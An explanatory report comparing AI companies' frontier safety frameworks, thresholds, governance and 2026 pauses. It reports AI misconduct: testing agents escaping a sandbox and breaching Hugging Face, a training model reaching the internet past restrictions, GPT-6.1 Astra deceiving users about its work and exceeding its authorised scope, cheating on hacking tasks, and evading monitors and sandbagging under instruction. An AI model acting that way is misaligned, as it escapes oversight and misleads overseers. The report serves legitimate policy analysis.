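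OpenAI has a similar provision with stricter conditions. It may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it rigorously confirms this, announces the change publicly, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind doesn't require itself to announce such a change or to remain more protective than the competitor.

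The table below shows when each company's safeguards apply.

| Developer | During training | Internal use | External release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security controls at High; wider safeguards at Critical | Protection against misalignment at High cyber, if use is large-scale; wider safeguards at Critical | Safeguards at High and Critical |
| Anthropic | Planned logging of critical AI development at the automated research threshold | Monitoring and reporting for sabotage risk; further measures for automated research | ASL-3 protections for weapons threats |
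| Google DeepMind | Security for the model's weights | Safeguards for high-risk uses, at the levels for AI research and stealth | Safeguards at every level |

Google DeepMind calls internal use "high-risk" when it involves work that could enable a severe threat, such as building internal security systems or automating AI research. It doesn't require extra safeguards against its own staff misusing a model for weapons or hacking, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough.

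### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Among the other four large developers, METR's December 2025 comparison found that Meta and Microsoft had conditions for halting development, while Amazon and xAI did not. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon said when or how often they would test their models and intended to draw out each model's full abilities. xAI did neither, a particular weakness because it relies heavily on benchmark scores. Any of the four may have changed its framework since.

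### The biological thresholds side by side

The three leading developers all worry about people using AI to make biological weapons, but they describe the people, the weapons and the starting point differently.

| Threshold | Who gets help? | To do what? | Compared with what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
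| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, working alone, complete the full production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
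| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Design and use a new weapon, all the way through, without one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, Tracked level | People with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |
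| Google DeepMind, Critical level | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

A model might be able to help a chemistry graduate make a known poison and use it to kill about fifty people, but be unable to help with anything worse. Read literally, OpenAI's High level covers this model, because the graduate fits OpenAI's definition of a novice and the poison is a known chemical threat. The model would probably not reach Anthropic's CB-1, which requires serious potential for catastrophic damage. It might reach Google DeepMind's Tracked level but not its Critical level. OpenAI could exclude the model by interpreting "known threats" as those that could cause severe harm, which it defines as starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but the High threshold itself sets no minimum level of harm.

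A model could be no use to novices but enable an expert to develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones, without helping the expert work out how to spread it. Such a model seems to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. It would fall short of Anthropic's CB-2, which requires a model to help a team through the whole process, including dissemination. It might not reach any of Google DeepMind's levels, which refer only to people with low to medium resources, though the company doesn't say how much money or training counts as "medium".

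OpenAI's baseline, the tools of 2021, is close to Google DeepMind's in practice because those tools didn't include today's chatbots. Anthropic's CB-2 differs more, because it doesn't count help that a 2023 model could already give. Anthropic also revised the CB-2 definition in May 2026, so its verdicts on models from before and after that date aren't strictly comparable.

### Automated AI research

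For automated AI research, the companies try to put numbers on a process that nobody has seen before.

| Developer | Threshold based on what AI can do | Threshold based on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | An AI research scientist with superhuman ability | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Twice the rate of progress expected without significant AI help, plausibly because of automation and likely to accelerate further |
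| Google DeepMind | A model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | AI use has made progress substantially faster than historical rates |

Suppose automation tripled a company's rate of progress, with signs of further acceleration. That would meet Anthropic's test of a doubling, and probably Google DeepMind's looser test of "substantially", but not OpenAI's test of a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI would already have classed the model as High, which for this category requires only security controls. Cost can also change the result. A model that could replace every researcher at four times the cost of employing them would meet Anthropic's definition but not Google DeepMind's.

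Doubling the rate of AI progress, as Anthropic defines it, is a bigger change than it sounds because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power in a year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate means achieving that gain in one year.

Anthropic changed this threshold again in July 2026. It decided that AI doing much of the research wouldn't count as dramatic acceleration if overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress had slowed. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The decision fits that purpose, but it means a company could depend heavily on AI researchers without crossing the threshold, until the models could replace its whole research staff. Anthropic admits that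 the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Loss of control

The companies' loss-of-control thresholds measure different things. Google DeepMind considers whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. OpenAI's tiers combine stealth with skill at long, complex work. Anthropic's threshold requires only moderate independence and stealth, but it also depends on how heavily people rely on the model and what it has access to.

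A model with moderate stealth could be below Anthropic's threshold in a sealed test environment, then cross it when staff give it access to the company's code. Its Google DeepMind level wouldn't change, because that level describes what the model could do without additional safeguards. OpenAI might still place the model in Tier 1 if its work was below expert level.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes get past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Tier 2 requires a model to evade detection "reliably", so sometimes getting past the monitors may not be enough. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether it could rule out a serious loss of control, which looks like a harder standard for such a model to pass.

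OpenAI also has some reassuring evidence, as Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. But this result is about how the model tends to behave, whereas OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers are mostly based on capabilities. Neither of OpenAI's September announcements about Astra places it in one of these tiers.

### Protecting the weights

Anthropic and Google DeepMind use a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, to describe some of their security goals. Its levels are written SL2, SL3 and so on, and higher levels are meant to stop more capable thieves. OpenAI uses its own standard.

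| Threat | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | ASL-3 security | OpenAI's High standard | SL2+ |
| New biological weapons | Own plan: ASL-3 protections or stronger. Industry recommendation: roughly SL4 | Critical standard, not specified in the 2025 edition | No separate threshold |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High standard; Critical standard not specified | SL2+ |
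| Faster or automated AI research | Own plan: research into stronger security. Industry recommendation: roughly SL4 | High standard; Critical standard not specified | SL3 for acceleration, SL4 for full automation |

Google DeepMind added "SL2+" to the scale. It means SL2 with extra measures, such as background checks and mock attacks by skilled hackers, to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. SL3 may add measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights on their own, and SL4 may isolate the weights further and strengthen data centre security.

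Google DeepMind recommends only SL2+ security for models that greatly help with cyberattacks, although it acknowledges that states might want to steal such models. It expects automated defences and society's adaptation to limit the damage, and it doesn't think stronger security would be worth the harm to innovation. That argument depends on defenders adapting quickly, so it would be less convincing for a model like Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws without human guidance. Defenders can't repair a flaw until they know about it.

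Anthropic and Google DeepMind also treat insiders differently. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. It argued that the weapons threat comes mainly from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that they are more likely to bypass those safeguards through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. Google DeepMind designed SL2+ partly to address insiders, although it also thinks the people who would benefit most from help with weapons are unlikely to steal a model.

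OpenAI's governance framework lists specific practices, such as encrypting unreleased weights, requiring more than one person to approve access, keeping detailed logs and restricting outgoing network traffic by default. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI added stricter isolation and encrypted the checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. These measures are sensible, but without a shared scale it is hard to tell whether they are stronger or weaker than SL2+.

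Google DeepMind's levels are all less binding than the table might suggest, because the company can accept lower security if it judges the existing measures adequate, for instance because they match what other companies apply to similar models. It argues that strong security does little for society unless the whole field adopts it, since thieves can target the company with the weakest protection.

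### Where current models stand

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and on September 1 it decided that Astra had reached that level.

OpenAI based that decision on automated tests and expert assessments. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

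In the expert assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer after the browser opened a single file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are strong evidence of dangerous ability, but OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples cover only a few, so the company must have relied on further evidence or extrapolated.

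OpenAI's safeguards for Astra deal with malicious users and with harmful actions by the model itself. In tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still succeeded, OpenAI also uses classifiers and restricts access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI tested whether the model would cheat on very difficult or impossible hacking tasks by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI modelled the test on the Hugging Face break-in, so the result may be better evidence that Astra won't repeat that incident than that it will behave well in unfamiliar situations.

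Anthropic has determined that Claude Opus 5.5 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so the company's policy calls for ASL-3 protections or better. The verdicts on Opus 5.5 and Astra concern different threats, so they can't be used to tell which model is safer. The levels of Google DeepMind's current Gemini models are unconfirmed.

### A proposal for a common measure

OpenAI has suggested a way to make capability limits more comparable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December 1. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

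OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. The current thresholds are very different, because each describes a particular threat. A limit based on general ability could cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for, but it wouldn't show whether a model was especially good at designing pathogens, for example.

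Perplexity also has technical problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to an InfoCom report citing TechCrunch. A model could therefore become considerably more capable while its score stayed the same. OpenAI's published figures for its own models come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

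## Who decides whether to go ahead, and what has made companies stop?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and only the board can overrule him. Anthropic and Google DeepMind involve more people in the decision. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed training several times, and OpenAI also restricted one release and cancelled another. The companies' frameworks did not clearly require most of these decisions.

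### Who advises, who decides and who can say no

Before a release that OpenAI's framework covers, staff write two reports. The Capabilities Report contains the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The Safeguards Report covers the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

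The group has no veto. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive, or someone he designates, who makes every go/no-go decision and can accept the residual risk. The company's leadership can also make decisions without the group, and OpenAI states in its 2025 framework that the group can't "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, so a member who opposed a release that leadership badly wanted might worry about not being reappointed.

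OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the framework. They could probably find out if the chief executive overruled the group, but the public might not, because OpenAI promises to publish its own reasoning for major releases but not the group's recommendation.

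OpenAI's board oversees the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. The framework doesn't require the board to approve a release beforehand. OpenAI runs its models on its own servers, so the board could withdraw a model after release, but withdrawing it wouldn't undo an attack already carried out with it.

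OpenAI described a slightly different process in November 2026. It said that a safety review takes place before each stage of a model's life, that the Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The word "may" makes it unclear which decisions the group reviews.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final judgement together. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The 2026 policy seems to give the board and the Trust more power. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), finds that the "CSO" (presumably the chief science officer), the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each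 veto major advances in capability. If he is right, Anthropic gives a veto to people outside both management and the board, which OpenAI does not. But he also finds no check that a model has to pass before release, so an ordinary release might never reach the people with vetoes.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the February 2025 edition of its framework, when a model reached an alert threshold, one or more of three councils had to approve the company's response plan: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The councils' role was therefore more than advisory, but the edition didn't specify which council had to approve which plan. Whether the April 2026 edition keeps this arrangement is unconfirmed.

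### When a framework tells a company to stop

OpenAI's framework has two main stopping rules. OpenAI can't release a model rated High until the safeguards are good enough, and it must halt development of one rated Critical until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. The rules are clear, but OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt and judges whether it has met that standard.

The rules also include the exception for competition described in the previous section, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and publish enough information to support its claim that they are. OpenAI says the requirement to remain more protective is meant to avoid a race to the bottom on safety.

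The conditions restrain OpenAI least when a competitor is most reckless. If a competitor releases a model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its safeguards and still be the more careful company. It could also argue that overall risk had barely changed, because anyone who wanted dangerous help could already get it elsewhere. The requirement to announce the change is probably the most useful condition, because it gives outsiders a chance to object.

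Marginal risk can also affect a decision without any announcement. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI tells it to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A rival's release could make weaker safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review, so OpenAI might never need to use the exception. The framework doesn't explain how to tell when a rival's release should be handled in an ordinary review and when it calls for the exception.

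The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's framework allowed general release of a model that had reached a Critical Capability Level only after a governance body had found its safety case adequate. This rule can block a release, but the company also considers competitors' models when it judges what risk is acceptable.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to have the strictest rule of the three, a promise to pause if the required safeguards weren't ready in time. It removed that promise in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy replaced version 2.2.

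The new policy makes Anthropic's caution depend on its competitors. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will hold back a dangerous model if the company leads the field. If competitors have strong safety measures, it plans to at least match them, unless it makes a considerable effort and fails. Otherwise, it intends to keep pace with competitors even if a release would be unsafe by its own standards.

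Anthropic's reason is the collective action problem described earlier. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protection, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic had three goals for the policy: pushing the company to develop protections, trying out practices that others could copy, and building agreement about the risks. He thinks version 3.0 still achieves them.

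Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that fixed levels were useful because they constrained the company. If a safeguard became expensive, Anthropic had to implement it anyway or publicly admit that it had broken its promise. Now it has to make a strong argument that a model is safe, but it judges that argument itself, and a company that badly wants to release a model can usually convince itself that its argument is strong. He also objects that people had made important decisions based on the old promise.

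He also worries that without a promise to pause, Anthropic may stop preparing for a pause and then find that it can't pause. A company that has made that promise has to stay able to keep it, for example by avoiding contracts or spending plans that it could only meet by releasing the next model on time.

He also complains about the timing. Anthropic publishes full risk reports every three to six months, while new models come out about every two months. The policy partly deals with this by requiring Anthropic to explain what has changed since the last report when it releases a new model, or within 30 days of realising that an internal model calls for an update. But an explanation that comes with a release, or after the company has started using a model internally, can do little to prevent that release or use.

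Peter Wildeford, another critic whom Mowshowitz cites, argued that if Anthropic doesn't meet the standards it recommends for the whole industry, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-regulation has largely failed.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a long pause. If the safeguards for some future model took three years to develop, a company that stopped for three years would probably have little influence on what happened next. The argument is much less convincing for a pause of a few weeks, which the events of 2026 suggest a leading company can survive. The critics are also right that Anthropic no longer has a rule outsiders could use to tell in advance when it must stop. It could have kept the promise for short pauses and set a limit on how long it would wait for its competitors.

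### The record so far

| Date | Decision | Trigger | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI add protections against weapons misuse | They can't rule out that a model has reached a biological threshold | Mostly |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and some work on Astra | The Hugging Face break-in; signs that Astra may be Critical in cybersecurity | Partly |
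| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with limits on its strongest cyber abilities | Astra reaches the Critical level | It required effective safeguards, but not these limits in particular |
| September 2026 | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training gets unauthorised internet access | No |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding its authorised scope | Not clearly |
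| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic announces that its next pre-training run will start in January instead of November | A decision to raise its safety and security standards | No |

### Precautions in 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, though it hadn't established that the model had done so. Its framework at the time required the protections in this case, because a model needed them unless Anthropic could show that it was far enough below the threshold.

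OpenAI faced the same problem a few weeks later. It recalled in 2026 that its models had been approaching the High level for biology in June 2025, when it described how it would strengthen its safeguards, testing and security. Its framework calls for this work to begin once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. In July 2025, the company treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology without definite proof that it had reached that level.

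In these cases the frameworks worked as their designers intended, and the uncertainty led both companies to apply more protection. But both had safeguards ready and released their models, so these cases don't show whether the frameworks could hold back a model whose safeguards weren't ready.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the August pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research computing clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work separately before letting it restart.

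The August 7 finding that Astra might be Critical gave OpenAI a second reason for caution, although Astra was not involved in the break-in. The company paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. On August 18, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, and the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

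OpenAI's framework has no rule that a serious incident must stop training, so the company went further than it had promised when it paused after the break-in. Under the 2025 edition, OpenAI is supposed to check any evidence that its safeguards aren't working and review whether they are sufficient.

The break-in also exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company hadn't monitored the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. At the time, OpenAI mainly monitored models that its staff were using and major training runs, and didn't monitor every other run that used tools. Similarly, the framework's misalignment safeguards for High cyber models apply to large-scale internal use. But the break-in happened during an evaluation, which is often when a model first has both the ability and the opportunity to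 attack something.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all tool-using training and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system reports a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

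OpenAI also replayed the recorded break-in with the new system switched on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026). In the real incident, the agents took more than 30 further hours to breach Hugging Face, so the alert would have left plenty of time to stop them. However, a known incident is an easier test than a new one, and OpenAI was testing its own system.

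The framework did apply to Astra, and its rule on halting development may have required more than OpenAI did. OpenAI halted only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. OpenAI could argue that "cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "has reached", or that the new controls were the specification the rule requires. Both arguments are defensible, but nobody outside the company could have predicted which one it would rely on.

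In 2025, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level while the 2025 edition was still in force.

### GPT-6 Astra goes on sale with limits

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities, which OpenAI planned to open later to more people who defend computer systems.

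This is the clearest case of a threshold affecting a release. Astra's Critical level meant that OpenAI had to minimise the risk of severe harm before release, and its framework lists limiting access to trusted people as one method. The framework let OpenAI choose the method, so the company could have relied on refusals and monitoring alone if it had judged them good enough.

OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate work by companies and public agencies trying to fix their own security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Its monitors may also interrupt ordinary tasks, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI's willingness to accept these drawbacks suggests that it took the Critical level seriously. But the company had no published standard for Critical safeguards, so outsiders had to rely on its judgement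 that they were sufficient. Its September 1 announcement gave the company's own conclusion but not the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

### Eleven days in September

On September 20, a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions, gained limited access to the internet, and used it to consult a public chatbot. According to Business Today, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This was much better than in July, when nobody was monitoring the model.

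OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the company's November account, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026). The model did far less damage than the agents had done in July, and again no rule in the framework required a pause. OpenAI later said it had lost ground to its competitors by pausing, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine (2026).

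The company has also built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, without relying on each research project to shut itself down. This partly addresses Mowshowitz's worry about companies losing the ability to pause, because it makes stopping technically easier, but it doesn't reduce the commercial pressure to keep going.

### Would any threshold have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

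In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched less than a month earlier. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that the new model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went beyond what it was authorised to do, continuing with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the case was separate from the pause that month.

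None of OpenAI's three tracked categories covers a model lying about its work, because a model can do that without being any better at biology, hacking or AI research. The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's governance framework don't clearly cover it either. The second tier requires roughly expert-level work and a reliable ability to evade detection, but OpenAI's testers had caught GPT-6.1 Astra doing it.

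The Preparedness Framework does address deception indirectly, as part of a Research Category called undermining safeguards. If a model shows a tendency to deceive and is also High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI's argument for its safeguards has to hold despite that tendency. GPT-6.1 Astra probably met both conditions, since its predecessor was Critical in cybersecurity. The framework also treats lying to a user to please them as evidence that a model doesn't reliably follow instructions.

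Even so, OpenAI could probably have released the model without breaking its own rules. For each way severe harm could happen, the framework lets the company rely on a single strong argument. If OpenAI believed its monitors would catch a dangerous action in time, it could accept a model that sometimes lied. Most lies about whether a task is finished also fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

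The other companies' thresholds might not have stopped it either. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI might apply if people relied on the model for important work, but at that threshold Anthropic plans to monitor and report. Google DeepMind would ask whether the model was stealthy enough to undermine human control, and a model caught in ordinary testing might well not be.

Sam Altman said OpenAI cancelled the model in the "normal course" of business, because it wouldn't have been good for users. That is probably accurate and a little worrying. OpenAI held back the model for the kind of behaviour that its frameworks treat as a warning sign of losing control, but it seems to have seen that behaviour as a product-quality problem. Under more commercial pressure, the company could have released the model without breaching any published limit.

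A developer could easily write a rule that would have barred the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It could promise not to release a model that is clearly less honest, or clearly less likely to stay within its limits, than the one it replaces. The rule would be harder to apply, because a new model might do better on some measures of honesty and worse on others, and someone would have to decide whether it was "clearly" worse.

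### Anthropic's delay until January

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes him as wanting time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

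According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. During those 14 days, the company can still use the model for safety work once it has cleared the model for internal use.

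Anthropic also postponed some launches while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and delayed the full internal deployment of one advanced model for more testing and monitoring. *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* (UA.News, 2026) reports these delays, citing the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

Nothing in Anthropic's policy appears to have required the pre-training delay. Nine months earlier, the company had removed its general promise to pause, and what remained of that promise depended on whether it led the field. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic had feared that a careful company would lose too much by stopping alone, but it still chose to stop for a short time.

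A capability threshold couldn't easily have triggered this delay, because nobody could test a model that didn't exist yet. A company deciding whether to start pre-training has to base that decision on forecasts of what the model will be able to do, and on whether its security and monitoring are ready. OpenAI's framework allows for this to a small extent, since it requires extra safeguards for models that the company forecasts will reach the Critical level. Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if its safety and security work hasn't produced adequate results by January, so the decision to start will also depend on its own judgement of what is adequate.

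## How far can outsiders hold a company to its framework?

Outsiders can grade a company's framework, and California can fine a large developer for breaking its own. Neither achieves much when the company has written only that it "may consider" doing something. European Union law goes further because it sets requirements that the company didn't write. In late 2026, members of Congress proposed letting the US government block dangerous models, but the proposals are not yet law.

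### How SaferAI graded twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, carried out the study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its researchers adapted 65 criteria from industries with long experience of managing danger, such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally towards the overall score:

- Risk identification: how the company finds risks and works out how each could lead to harm.
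- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would warn that it is getting close to that limit.
- Risk treatment: what the safeguards are, and how the company knows they work.
- Risk governance: who decides, who can challenge the decision and who checks afterwards.

SaferAI scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 50 percent means it gives decent information but leaves important gaps. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers who disagree with a score can see where they differ.

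| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
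| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best practice of all twelve combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, so that result deserves some caution.

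SaferAI calculated the bottom row by combining the best score that any company earned on each criterion. A company that copied all of those practices would score 54 percent, three times the median. Companies outside the five leading developers (which SaferAI lists as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) earned the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may have good ideas that the leaders have missed. They may also find it easier to make ambitious promises that their models are unlikely to test soon.

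The gap between the median and the combined best practice is largest for governance, at 55 percentage points. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees, chief risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and a few AI companies have adopted some of them. G42 scored 90 percent for its management risk committee, but ten of the other eleven companies scored zero or close to it. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit.

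The gap for risk analysis is only 22 points, because even the best practice is poor. SaferAI suggests that companies have not adopted good governance practices that already exist, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. A company therefore deserves more blame for lacking an internal auditor, whom it could appoint next month, than for failing to calculate the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic, which nobody can yet do reliably.

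### What the frameworks leave out

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. A complete definition would combine a probability with a severity. One of SaferAI's examples is a less than 1 percent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI defines how large a severe harm is but not what probability of one it would accept. xAI gives a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but has no equivalent for loss of control.

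Unless a company states its risk tolerance, outsiders can't check whether its safeguards are strong enough, because they don't know what the safeguards have to achieve. SaferAI wanted companies to pair measurements of a model's capabilities with measurements of its safeguards. For example, a model with a certain level of hacking ability would need safeguards that jailbreaks defeat less than 1 percent of the time. No company scored above 10 percent for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse.

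The scores for finding unknown risks were even lower. Nine companies got zero and the other three got at most 10 percent. Most companies start their frameworks from a fixed list of threats and explain little about how they would notice a threat missing from it. In its first framework, OpenAI promised a team to look for new categories of risk, but the current edition has no such commitment. The team might have been useful in 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over deceptive behaviour that none of its tracked categories covered.

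All twelve companies also scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A company can therefore invite independent testers and still control what they publish, which makes the testing much less useful to everyone else.

### When the wording gets weaker

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working on its study, so the researchers could compare the editions.

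| Developer | Earlier edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February and August 2025 | Outside testers would test its safeguards | No commitment to outside testing of safeguards |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, February and September 2025 | It "will" update safety cases using new tests and threat models | It "may" update them if monitoring after release makes this necessary |
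| Google DeepMind | AI research threshold with an example: twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress | Progress "substantially" faster than historical rates |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

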